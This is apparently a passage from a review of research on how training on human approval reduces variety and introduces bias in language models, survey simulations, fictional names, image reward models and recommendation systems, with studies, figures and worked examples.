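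Larger models gained about 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. The quality of the poems, as rated by an AI judge, changed little overall, though the smaller models did slightly worse when writing several answers at once.

The researchers tested factual accuracy on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. Models were right 31.0% of the time when asked for one answer and 32.9% of the time with verbalized sampling. The second figure counts only the answer the model gave the highest probability. A user who picked one of the five at random could well do worse, because when a question has one right answer and the five differ, some of them must be wrong.

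Verbalized sampling slightly reduced accuracy on questions with many right answers, such as naming a US state. With one answer per request, 100 replies covered only 10% of the possible right answers, but essentially all the replies were correct. Verbalized sampling raised coverage to 67% and made the set of answers a much better match for the real range of cases, though the share of correct replies fell to 96%.

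More varied output from one model can also make a model trained on it more accurate. Zhang's team had models write 1,000 maths problems, had a separate model solve them, and trained smaller models on the results. Before this training, the smaller models averaged 32.8% on three maths tests. Their average fell to 30.6% after training on problems written one at a time, and rose to 36.1% after training on problems written using verbalized sampling.

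Karouzos and colleagues say that prompting or other changes after training cannot solve the problem alone, which may seem to contradict these results. Their test only switched off the models' reasoning. They did not ask for several answers at once, so they could not see the variety that this brings out.

Zhang and colleagues derived their method from the theory of typicality bias, but the method should work whatever caused the narrowing, so its success is not evidence for the theory. Suppose a model always tells the same joke, either because training rewarded the highest-scoring joke or because the examples it imitated were all alike. If someone asks for five jokes, repeating that joke five times would be a bad answer in both cases, so a model that follows instructions will look for four others.

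The Tülu 3 experiment gives a more specific reason for doubt. With verbalized sampling, the variety of the poems stayed at around 30% at every stage of training. After fine-tuning, but before preference training began, this was already about 10 points higher than when the model was asked for one poem at a time. Tülu 3's preference data therefore could not have removed the variety that the method recovered at that stage.

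After DPO, variety fell by half for single poems but hardly changed for lists, so the gap between them grew to about 20 points. DPO evidently changed which poem the model wrote first much more than the range of poems it could write. Typicality bias would have this effect, but so would anything else that taught the model to favour the highest-scoring poem.

Zhang's team also asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and give a probability for each, and the average probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in web text. They take this as evidence that the spread learned by the base model survives later training. They may well be right, but a model that has learned that people write about California more than Wyoming could give similar probabilities, regardless of why it had said "California" every time.

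## How trained models describe groups of people

A model that keeps naming California when asked for a US state does little harm, but the same habit matters more when the model is used to represent people. Researchers now use models as stand-ins for survey respondents, and companies such as Qualtrics have begun trials of panels made up of these simulated respondents. Because real people have answered the same questions, researchers can also use the simulations to test accuracy, in the sense of how closely the models' answers match the real spread of answers.

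Researchers give a model a description of a person, such as a 40-year-old woman with a degree who lives in a city, and then ask it a survey question. They repeat this for hundreds or thousands of descriptions and compare the simulated answers with real ones, looking at the average answer, the spread within each group and the differences between groups.

A simulation can get the average nearly right and still have large errors in the other two. Suppose 60 of 100 townspeople and 45 of 100 villagers in a survey favour a new road. One simulation gives everyone their group's majority answer, while another picks answers at random in the true proportions.

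| | Real answers | Always the group's majority answer | Random answers in the true proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Townspeople in favour | 60% | 100% | about 60% |
| Villagers in favour | 45% | 0% | about 45% |
| Everyone in favour | 52.5% | 50% | about 52.5% |
| Gap between the groups | 15 points | 100 points | about 15 points |
| Individuals it gets right | – | 57.5% | about 51% |

The majority-answer simulation correctly identifies the majority answer in both groups, comes close to the overall average and predicts more individuals correctly. But it leaves out everyone who disagrees with most of their neighbours, and it turns a modest difference between town and village into a total one. Rewarding correct guesses about individuals would push a model towards this kind of simulation.

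This simulation makes the members of each group too alike and also exaggerates the difference between the groups. The first error can occur without the second. If 60% of townspeople and 55% of villagers supported a proposal, always giving the majority answer would show everyone in both groups supporting it, which would hide the difference between them.

### Members who are too alike

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people in the United States, across 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Both answered open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society. For nearly every identity and measure, the models' answers varied less than the people's. When the researchers placed the answers on five-point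 scales, 100 answers from a GPT model tended to cover only three of the points. Raising GPT-4's sampling temperature made its answers nonsensical before they varied in meaning as much as people's did.

Some answers also resembled outsiders imitating a group more than members describing themselves. When GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, it focused on being unable to see pictures of the border. This is a stereotype because it centres a political opinion on the trait that sets the group apart.

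In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) found more extreme sameness in questions that let people tick several answers. Doudkin, who works for the company Minds AI Labs, ran panels of up to 500 simulated people on three sets of questions from two surveys. No simulated person chose 66 of the 128 answer options, counting each option once for every model tested. With two of the five models, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, although 22% of real respondents had. A pull towards the most common answer would produce this result, because most real respondents had not visited one.

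The models were often more accurate when asked about the population directly than when simulating individual respondents. When Doudkin asked them what percentage of people would choose each option, their average error was 6.3 percentage points, compared with 12.4 for the simulated panels.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 replies. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. They then had it simulate answers to 100 survey questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. On average, 46% of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. Asking GPT-4o for the percentages in a single request cut this to 22%.

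In a smaller set of repeated trials, GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times for 57% of the pairings of a described person with a question. A real person would often repeat an answer too, but each description contained only six facts, including age, income and political party, and people who share all six can still disagree. Varying the order of the options, the wording of the question and the layout of the prompt lowered the mismatch from 46% to 36%, so some of the missing variety can be recovered without retraining.

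### Differences that are too large

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested three base models and the finished models built from them, measuring the differences between six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants, on 59 questions about economics. The finished models exaggerated the differences to about twice their real size, while the base models shrank them to about 70%. The finished models' answers were also much more alike in wording.

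The sharpening described earlier can exaggerate differences between groups. If training raised probabilities to the power of 3, support for the road would rise from 60% to 77% among townspeople and fall from 45% to 35% among villagers. The gap would grow from 15 points to 42, even though the calculation involves no stereotypes.

The results of a study of musical taste are harder to explain this way. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a 2012 American survey in which 9,249 people said which of 17 genres they liked. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 each simulated every respondent at least 15 times. Real people liked 24% of the genres on average, while the simulated people liked between 40% and 46%. Folk music appealed to 19% of real respondents but 82% of those simulated by GPT-4.1.

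This excess of liking doesn't fit either usual sense of a pull towards the typical. Classic rock was the only genre that most real people said they liked, so a model that always gave the most common answer would produce people who liked only classic rock, or about 6% of the genres. A pull towards the average would leave the share of genres liked near 24%.

The models may instead have described an ideal, such as the open-minded listener. Ma and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may reward agreeable answers, or that web text contains much discussion of music but little evidence of what ordinary people like. They did not include base models in the comparison, so they could not test either idea. General agreeableness also doesn't fully explain the results, because all three models underestimated how many people like reggae and Latin music.

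The same simulations exaggerated many group differences. With other characteristics held fixed, real women were about 11 percentage points more likely than men to like Broadway musicals, but the simulated gap was about 56 points. Real white respondents were 10 points more likely than others to like folk, but the simulated gap was 48 points. The simulations also reversed some differences. Real white respondents were somewhat more likely than others to like pop music, while simulated white respondents were less likely.

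A stereotype explains the gap for folk better than sharpening the true proportions does. Stereotypes exaggerate whatever sets a group apart, like red hair among the Irish. Sharpening would have closed the gap by pushing both groups towards zero, since "no" was the majority answer among white respondents and among everyone else.

Models often get the direction of a difference between groups right. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found in a preregistered test that simulated respondents largely predicted which questions would divide people, and in which direction, on three of four group characteristics. They also ranked 22 questions by average answer fairly well (a correlation of 0.71), but they agreed with one another more than people did. A researcher could reasonably use simulated respondents to choose questions for a real survey, but not to estimate how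 divided the public is.

### What comparisons with base models add

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson mainly blame flattening on learning to predict text, which they say rewards the likelier answer. They also think that alignment, the later training meant to make a model behave as people want, probably made the two GPT models especially flat. They did not test a base model. One of their four models flattened groups even though its fine-tuning data left out moralising answers, so the effect does not require such answers. But learning to predict text ideally reproduces the real spread of answers, so it should not make them uniform by itself.

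Evidence from base models also counts against their main explanation. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, had models answer World Values Survey questions as people from 12 countries, then divided the spread of the simulated answers by the spread of real people's answers. The ratio was 1.22 for the base model Llama 3.1 70B, so its answers varied more than real people's. The ratio fell to 0.59 when supervised fine-tuning turned that model into Tülu 3, and was 0.64 after DPO. Throughout, the models got about half of the individual answers right. Giving the most common answer to every question would have scored 52.6%, almost exactly GPT-4o's score.

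Fine-tuning lowered the ratio unevenly, to 0.81 for the five Western countries and 0.43 for the other seven, although the two groups had started level. Ziaei then trained the DPO version further on comparisons built from real survey answers. The resulting model predicted individual answers more accurately than any other in the study, but kept only 11% of the real spread for Nigeria. On whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, the model's answer was "never" for all 1,544 simulated people, while real Kenyans averaged 3.4 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The comparisons were based on respondents' own answers rather than on which outputs people liked, so preference training can reduce the spread of a group's answers even without human approval.

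These ratios need careful reading because Ziaei used only each model's single most likely answer. A short description does not determine what a person thinks, so even an ideal predictor used in this way would keep only about 31% of the real spread. A ratio of 0.59 is therefore not proof of flattening, though Nigeria's 11% is well below what the descriptions could support. Some of the base model's extra spread may also be error. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found that base models gave many more invalid answers and less stable answers than tuned ones, while tuned models varied less than people.

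Jang and colleagues compared base and finished models on simple tasks, such as answering A and B in given proportions. In three model families, the average mismatch with the target was about 20% for the base models and between 34% and 54% for the finished ones. One of the finished models, from Mistral, had been fine-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the OLMo 2 family, fine-tuning and DPO each added about nine percentage points, so preference training had a larger effect here than in Ziaei's surveys. But AI judges supplied the preferences for both OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, so neither result directly measures the effect of human approval.

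The base models that Grief-Albert and colleagues tested understated group differences, which suggests that the exaggeration arises during later training. They compared only base and finished models, so they can't say at which stage it arises.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 collections of human answers. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where people mostly agreed and worsened them where people were divided. A model that leans towards the majority answer would show this pattern, since that answer makes up nearly the whole distribution when almost everyone agrees.

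### Elias and the lighthouse

The names of fictional characters can be compared with public records, which show how much real names vary. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. When nothing was done to vary the names, each model's most common name accounted for more than a fifth of its characters on average. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the most frequent names in all four languages.

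These names differ from the ones parents choose most often. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most frequent names in the stories was among the five most popular in official records. In French, only Leo was on both lists, and it went to 16.6% of characters but 0.7% of babies. When the researchers banned each model's 20 favourite names, the models repeatedly used other names, such as Hemlock. The share of characters in English stories whose names appeared in American records fell from 52% to 20%.

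Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite raters' liking for the familiar as a root cause of models repeating the same names in fiction, but they did not test this. Such a liking should lead models to favour names that people often meet, and their own figures fit that badly. Models also differ in which names they repeat. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) found that Google's Gemini favours Aris Thorne, while OpenAI's GPT favours Elara Voss. Models disagree outside fiction too. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine models where travellers would fly, among other choices, and found little agreement even on the most likely destinations.

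The names that models favour can be untypical of written stories as well as of real people. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) examined 20,000 stories from four models. Half of the stories featured a lighthouse, and 88% contained at least one of 11 words, such as "Elias", "lighthouse" or "clockmaker". "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words, compared with 2.7 times in published novels and about 4 times in fiction from the web. The models had lost variety by converging on something rare, which would not happen if they had only exaggerated the patterns of ordinary fiction.

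Hamilton and Mimno then searched the developer's published data for the later training of Olmo 3. Only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. This points towards the later stages, but the researchers counted only the preferred story in each pair. If the rejected stories used the name Elias just as often, the comparisons would not have taught the model to use the name more. Even if the preferred stories used it more, the reason might not be a judge's taste, because the preferred answers for this version of Olmo 3 came from a stronger model, which may have passed on the names it used most often.

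## Image generators

A preference for a certain kind of face or lighting in pictures is easier to see than a preference for familiar wording in text. Most image generators start from random noise, like television static, and turn it step by step into a picture that fits the user's request, or prompt. Developers have people compare the results and train a reward model on their choices. They use its scores to train generators further, to pick the best of several pictures and to rank rival generators.

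### Instructions to raters

Many of these reward models learned from one of four public collections of comparisons. For Pick-a-Pic, people typed their own prompts into a web app and chose between two of the resulting pictures. Hired annotators made the choices for ImageRewardDB and HPDv2. HPDv3 combines annotators' choices with those of people using Midjourney, a commercial image generator, who chose among pictures made from their own prompts. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) points out that the instructions differed between collections. The sizes in the table come from *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), which introduced HPDv3, the newest of the four.

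| Collection | Reward model | What raters had to consider | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | PickScore | Which picture they personally preferred | 584,000 |
| ImageRewardDB | ImageReward | Match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness | 137,000 |
| HPDv2 | HPSv2 | Aesthetic appeal, match to the prompt and image quality | 798,000 |
| HPDv3 | HPSv3 | Aesthetic quality, match to the prompt and coherence (hired annotators only) | 1.17 million |

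Pick-a-Pic's raters and Midjourney's users judged pictures made from their own prompts, so they knew what they wanted, while hired annotators had only the wording of the prompt to go by. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that HPDv2's annotators had to put image quality ahead of the match to the prompt. The guideline for HPDv3 included the instruction "do not only consider the text and image correlation". An annotator following either set of instructions could choose the picture that was further from the request.

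Ma and colleagues also selected their annotators and filtered their data. Twenty professional artists judged 600 pairs of pictures, and candidates had to give the accepted answer on at least 16 of 20 of those pairs. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each new pair, and the researchers trained HPSv3 on pairs with a confidence score of at least 95%. In *Position* (not the paper on factual accuracy with the same short title), Wenqi Guo's team object that the researchers used only such pairs, which discards the disagreement where unusual tastes would show up.

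The objection is partly right. HPSv3 was trained on 1,522,000 pairs, and Ma and colleagues state the 95% threshold for 652,000 (43%) of them. They used a filtering model to choose another 250,000 from HPDv2. The other 620,000 were random samples from Pick-a-Pic and ImageRewardDB, and choices by Midjourney's users. The confidence score also isn't simply the share of annotators who agreed. One example pair scored 0.98 although one of its nine annotators disagreed.

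Leaving out image pairs that people disagree on removes some error, but a 60–40 split is also evidence that tastes differ. Without enough of these pairs, a reward model learns mainly from cases where nearly everyone agrees, such as a sharp picture against a botched one. Its scores for dim or blurred pictures that many people like are then based on those easier cases.

Annotators may also choose quickly. In the two examples that Ma and colleagues describe in detail, annotators took 9.6 and 5.7 seconds on average, and the fastest took about a second. People sometimes find difficult art rewarding after reconsidering it, and choices this quick leave little time for that.

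### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues tested whether a generated face's attractiveness influences how people judge its quality. They recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each person ranked the faces in 20 sets of four, some by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". Participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

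The researchers told participants that AI had generated all the faces, but half were real photographs of celebrities. The main test compared only the real photographs in each set, which should be about equally realistic. Participants tended to rank a photograph higher if they found it more attractive. This held under both the fidelity instruction ($p$ = 0.0018) and the aesthetic one ($p$ = 0.0006), but the link was weaker under the fidelity instruction ($p$ = 0.028 for the difference).

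Participants also tended to rank faces higher if they found them trustworthy, though the evidence for this was weaker. Familiarity had no significant effect. This counts against the simple idea that people prefer typical faces because they are easy to process, since familiar faces should be easy to process too. But with only 47 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and a face may seem familiar because it belongs to a known actor rather than because it is close to the average. The researchers did not measure averageness, and people in laboratory studies find averaged faces attractive, so a liking for the average could still explain part of the result.

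Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so their rankings may have influenced their ratings. Real photographs can also differ in lighting and sharpness, although none of those in the experiment was labelled "blurry" in the source collection.

The researchers used participants' choices to simulate contests between real and generated faces, to see how such a bias could affect a public ranking of image generators. They scored the contests with Elo ratings, as leaderboards such as LMArena do.

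| Contest | Average attractiveness of real faces | Average attractiveness of generated faces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less attractive real faces against more attractive generated ones | 34.1 | 67.9 | Generated faces lead by 124 points |
| More attractive real faces against less attractive generated ones | 63.5 | 53.7 | Real faces lead by 12 points |

A lead of 124 points corresponds to winning about 67% of matchups, and a lead of 12 to winning about 52%. The difference in attractiveness was much larger in the first contest, which helps to explain its more lopsided result. Because the researchers selected the faces in both contests for their attractiveness, the results show that a leaderboard could be distorted but not how distorted any real one is. Real leaderboards also cover landscapes, posters and much else.

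Reward models trained on human choices have a similar bias. Mannering and colleagues took 100 portraits and used software to strengthen or weaken 40 features one at a time, such as a pointed nose, pale skin or general attractiveness. In four of the five models they tested, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. For the fifth, ImageReward, the correlation was 0.30, and three other features correlated more strongly.

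The editing may have changed picture quality as well as the faces, but HPSv3's scores still correlated with attractiveness (0.35) on unedited photographs. Attractiveness was not among the five strongest correlates for CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text and is the starting point for several of these reward models. Preference training therefore probably added much of the bias.

ImageReward's weaker bias might be due to its instructions, which put the least emphasis on aesthetics. Its annotators also described each picture and scored its quality before ranking it, which may have made them look more carefully. But ImageReward was built on a different model, BLIP, so the instructions may not be the reason.

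The researchers then tested using a reward model to guide a generator. Their method, ReNO, leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the starting noise to raise the picture's reward score. The prompt was "a photo of an unattractive face". A separate model, trained on people's judgements of real faces, rated attractiveness from 0 to 1. After 20 adjustments guided by the reward model HPSv2.1, the average attractiveness of faces from the generator PixArt-α rose from 0.15 to 0.87. The reward score also rose, from 0.284 to 0.348, although the pictures no longer showed what the prompt asked for.

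Some of this bias is easy to remove from the scores. Mannering and colleagues estimated how much attractiveness contributed to each score and adjusted for it. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score from 0.33 to 0.09. Attractiveness is easier to remove than predictable wording, because a well-drawn face need not be attractive. The correction still depends on a model of attractiveness, which has its own biases.

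### Requests for ugly, blurred or sad pictures

Guo's team tested many other requests that go against common taste. They took 300 captions of ordinary photographs and used a language model to rewrite them to ask for features that raters usually mark down, such as blur, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. Generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewrite. The team used a large vision model to pick which picture fitted the rewritten caption better, and its choices agreed well with people's.

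The researchers gave the reward models the rewritten caption and both pictures, and checked whether the better match got the higher score. In a second test, they edited happy faces to look angry, fearful or sad, then gave the reward models a prompt that asked for the negative emotion. The table shows how often the right picture scored higher in each test, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

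| Model | Rewritten captions | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP (no preference training) | 96.5% | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| CLIP (no preference training) | 91.3% | – | – | – |
| PickScore | 85.1% | – | – | – |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv2.1 (listed as HPSv2 for emotions) | 56.5% | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 19% | 32% | 44% |

HPSv3 did worse than chance in every test. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the poster for the same paper, gives HPSv3's scores for four versions of one face: 14.6 for happy, 12.8 for sad, 11.4 for angry and 10.6 for afraid. The happy face scored highest even though the prompts described negative emotions.

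These errors are the clearest evidence of a conflict between winning approval and doing what the user asked. The requests were understandable, since BLIP and CLIP matched them to the right pictures. HPSv2.1, ImageReward and PickScore were built on models of those two kinds but were less accurate, which suggests that preference training reduced their accuracy. The comparison is less informative about HPSv3 because it was built on a different model, Qwen2-VL.

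PickScore's accuracy shows that training on approval does not have to make a reward model ignore unusual requests. This may be because all its raters had written their own prompts, while such raters supplied only about a third of HPSv3's training pairs. Someone who asked for a gloomy street would probably choose the gloomier picture, while an annotator who hadn't might choose the prettier one. If so, asking people what they "personally prefer" may work better than it sounds, if they are judging their own requests. PickScore still had a strong bias towards attractive faces, perhaps because few people ask for unattractive ones.

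The effect on generators also depended on the reward. DanceFlux is a version of the Flux generator trained further on scores from HPSv2.1 and CLIP. In about 64% of cases, its picture for the rewritten caption fitted that caption no better than its picture for the ordinary caption did. It drew happy faces well, but when asked for angry, sad or frightened ones, it often drew neutral or cheerful ones. A version of Stable Diffusion trained on PickScore also made more conventionally attractive pictures, but showed no detectable drop in how often it followed the rewritten captions.

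The preference for polish extends to real photographs and paintings. Guo's team collected 2,928 photographs whose photographers seem to have used blur, grain or odd lighting on purpose. For each one, they generated a clean picture of the same subject, then scored both against a prompt that asked for the original style. HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15.

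HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23 and Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, while Ma and colleagues report an average of 10.55 for pictures from the generator Kolors. The comparison is rough because the prompts were different, and HPSv3's makers designed it to rank generators rather than judge art. But a developer who used it as a reward would train a generator away from much of what museums collect.

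### Race, gender and sexualised pictures

Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO to test what else changes when a picture's score rises. Some prompts named a person's race and gender in an everyday setting, such as a Black woman holding a phone. When ReNO raised pictures' PickScore, the share that a classifier labelled as sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, though the prompts hadn't asked for such content. An earlier audit had found child sexual abuse material in the Pick-a-Pic data, so the pictures that people compared may have contributed to the rise.

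Other prompts named a job but not a race or gender. For these, the researchers found starting noise that made a generator draw a person of a chosen group, such as an Asian woman for "a photo of a doctor". They then raised the picture's score. Software classified each face by comparing it with portraits of people who had reported their race and gender. Of the pictures that first showed someone who was not White, 89% ended up showing a White person with HPS, 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP. Pictures that first showed a White person nearly always still did. When the researchers lowered the scores instead, people of other races mostly stayed as they were.

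CLIP's 36% suggests that some of this drift comes from sources other than preference training, though the classifier relied on a version of CLIP and may make the same errors. ReNO changes only the starting noise and optimises strongly for the score, so the percentages do not measure how often an ordinary user would see such a change.

The direction of the gender changes varied. With ImageReward, more than 39% of the women in the job pictures became men. In Mannering and colleagues' test of plain portraits with HPSv2.1, 61 of 300 faces changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male, and many became younger. A general preference for one gender cannot explain both results. The difference may possibly come from the prompts, since assumptions about a job may affect how a picture of a worker is judged, while a portrait may be judged mainly on looks.

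Scores for jobs support this explanation. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared scores for similar pictures of men and women with American employment figures. Reward models tended to score men higher for jobs that mostly men do, and women higher for jobs that mostly women do. However, men also scored higher for many jobs in which women are the majority, but the reverse did not happen.

Image generators produced stereotyped images before developers trained them on these rewards. Federico Bianchi and colleagues reported in 2023 that widely available generators amplified demographic stereotypes. PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 first appeared that year, so training on their scores is unlikely to explain the finding. The web pictures and captions that generators learned from are a more likely source.

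Approval can also affect a generator before preference training, because developers often use models of aesthetic quality to choose its training pictures. An audit cited by Mannering and colleagues found that one such model, the LAION aesthetic predictor, scored pictures of women higher than pictures of men. Comparing a generator before and after preference training would miss any bias that such a filter had already introduced.

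### The "AI look"

Makers of image generators call the effect of these choices the "AI look", which usually means glossy skin, bright colours and a blurred background. In 2025, Black Forest Labs (BFL) released a version of its image generator Flux made with Krea, which sells image tools to artists. BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls this version "opinionated" and presents it as a cure for the oversaturated look. Krea (2026) complains that most image models produce something "polished, safe, and nice" when no style is specified.

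According to *Position*, Krea's team blamed the AI look on pooling different people's tastes, much as pooling votes on terse and ornate prose can favour a style that few people like best. They therefore trained Flux Krea on their own taste instead. Flux Krea followed the rewritten captions best of the Flux versions that Guo's team tested. BFL also reports that people liked it about as much as the company's closed FLUX1.1 pro, so raters evidently don't insist on the AI look when they have a good alternative.

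The AI look has causes other than preference training. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues describe how Krea built its next model from scratch. Excessive colour saturation was already common before supervised fine-tuning, and training on a small set of hand-picked pictures helped to correct it. Krea also kept AI-generated pictures out of the first stage of training, because even a small share of them biased the results. A generator could therefore acquire the AI look from other generators' pictures, as a chatbot can become repetitive by imitating other chatbots.

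Krea still uses human preferences, from staff who know the model's strengths and weaknesses. To stop a picture's appearance from outweighing how well it matches the prompt, Krea breaks each prompt into requirements that a model can check separately, and rewards pictures for meeting them. It uses separate rewards for legible text and for avoiding errors such as extra fingers.

Lee and colleagues also had to reward variety in the part of the system that expands a short prompt into a detailed one. When they made this reward too small, the results quickly became less varied. Training generally tends to favour whatever scores highest, which could explain this loss of variety even if raters do not like typical pictures. Krea has an interest in this account because it sells its models on their variety, and Lee and colleagues' report does not isolate the effect of each cause.

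There is a practical argument for a polished default. Most people who ask for a picture of a dog want an attractive one, and they may not know how to ask for good lighting. A company cannot learn each person's taste from a five-word prompt, so it makes sense to give them what most people like.

Guo's team accept that a system may follow general taste by default, but argue that it should not override an explicit request. Someone who asks for a blurred, lonely street has already rejected the default. The team found that Google's Nano Banana could make both polished pictures and deliberately unattractive ones, so developers don't have to give up a pleasing default to follow unusual requests.

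### Average, ideal or stereotype

For faces and style, raising a reward model's score mainly pulls images towards an ideal. Most people are less attractive than the highest-scoring faces, and most photographs are less carefully lit than the pictures that score well. Raising the score made a plain face attractive, whereas a pull towards the average would have left it alone or made it plainer. Stereotyping doesn't explain the bias towards attractive faces well either, because a stereotype would depend on the group in the picture, and the bias appeared even when the prompt was just "a photo of a face".

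The employment figures can't be used to tell a stereotype from a pull towards the most common case, although they seem to point to stereotypes. By this measure, a job is stereotypically female if women's share of it is higher than their share of the American workforce, which is 47.1%. Women are the majority in nearly all such jobs, and the only exceptions are those where their share is between 47.1% and 50%.

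Race is more informative, because White people are the majority in most American jobs, including many where another group is over-represented. A stereotype of those jobs would favour the over-represented group. HPS and ImageReward instead ranked pictures of White people highest on average across different kinds of prompt, including unflattering ones such as "dishonest". That looks more like a general bias towards the group that is probably most common in their training pictures than stereotypes about particular jobs.

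Whether a picture is typical also depends on the dataset. About 95% of the pictures in HPDv3 came from generators, so a glossy portrait that would be unusual in a family album may be ordinary there. For a reward model trained on such pictures, the ideal picture may be close to the typical one.

The old dispute about composite faces suggests a way to test whether approval pulls images towards the average or towards the ideal. Researchers could blend a large sample of faces into one composite and only the most attractive of them into another, then match the two for sharpness and smooth skin. If raters and reward models scored the first composite higher, that would support a pull towards the average, while a higher score for the second would support a pull towards the ideal.

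## Recommendation systems

Recommendation systems learned from people's approval long before chatbots did. A recommender predicts which films, songs or posts a person will choose and puts those first. It usually infers approval from clicks, plays or purchases.

Recommenders choose among existing items, while generators make new ones, and this difference affects the argument about typicality. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes the usual steps, in which the platform removes illegal posts, selects some candidates and ranks them for the user. Some 42 million people use Twitter (now X) each day and write about 400 million posts, but each person reads only a few hundred. Ranking therefore has a large influence on what people see, but it can't make an existing post blander. It can make new posts blander only if writers start to copy whatever ranks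 well.

The other difference is that a recommender can serve each user differently, so it can avoid the compromises that come from pooling people's tastes.

"Accurate" can mean that a recommender predicts what a user will choose, shows what the user would want on reflection, or shows true content. If someone always clicks on alarming headlines but wishes they didn't, a feed full of them is accurate as a prediction of clicks, but it isn't what the person would want on reflection, and the headlines may also be false.

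### Popularity bias and the feedback loop

*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) defines *popularity bias* as a recommender's tendency to favour popular items regardless of what the individual user likes. A popular item is typical only in that many people choose it, and the most popular song of the year may sound unlike any other.

One cause is that popular items have more recorded clicks and plays, so they account for more of the updates during training. According to *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025), this gives them disproportionate weight in what the recommender learns.

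Another cause is a feedback loop, in which a recommender shows an item, people click on it, and the recommender learns from the clicks to show it more. Suppose two songs are equally good, and people click on each one 10% of the time they see it. The recommender first shows each song 100 times, and by chance one gets 12 clicks and the other 8. The results of the next 1,000 showings depend on how the recommender uses those clicks.

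| How the recommender divides the next 1,000 showings | Expected total clicks | Share of clicks for the early leader |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 62 and 58 | 52% |
| In proportion to clicks so far | 72 and 48 | 60% |
| All to the song with more clicks | 112 and 8 | 93% |

Dividing the showings equally lets an early lead gained by luck fade, while dividing them in proportion to clicks preserves it. Showing only the leader makes that song almost totally dominant, although nobody prefers it. Comparing clicks per showing would not correct the error either, since the leader's rate is now about 10%, while the other song's stays at 8% because nobody sees it any more.

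Preference training can have a similar problem. If raters compare only answers that the current model writes, they can't choose an answer that the model has stopped writing.

### A music market with eight histories

In the real world, a song becomes a hit only once, so it is hard to know how much luck was involved. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, addressed this problem by creating several markets for the same songs. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and then download it for free.

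In each of two experiments, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers split the rest into eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, who also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The songs appeared in random order in the first experiment, but in the second, the worlds listed the most downloaded songs first, as the simplest popularity-based recommender does.

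In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. Success was also less predictable, in that a song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. The worlds had the same songs and similar people, so knowing more about either would not have made the outcome predictable. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could finish almost anywhere in the ranking.

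Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, where the order of the list reinforced the counts. That comparison is less reliable because 74% of participants in the second experiment were female, compared with 36% in the first. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which also have advertising and critics.

A later experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, secretly reversed the popularity ranking in a similar market with 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

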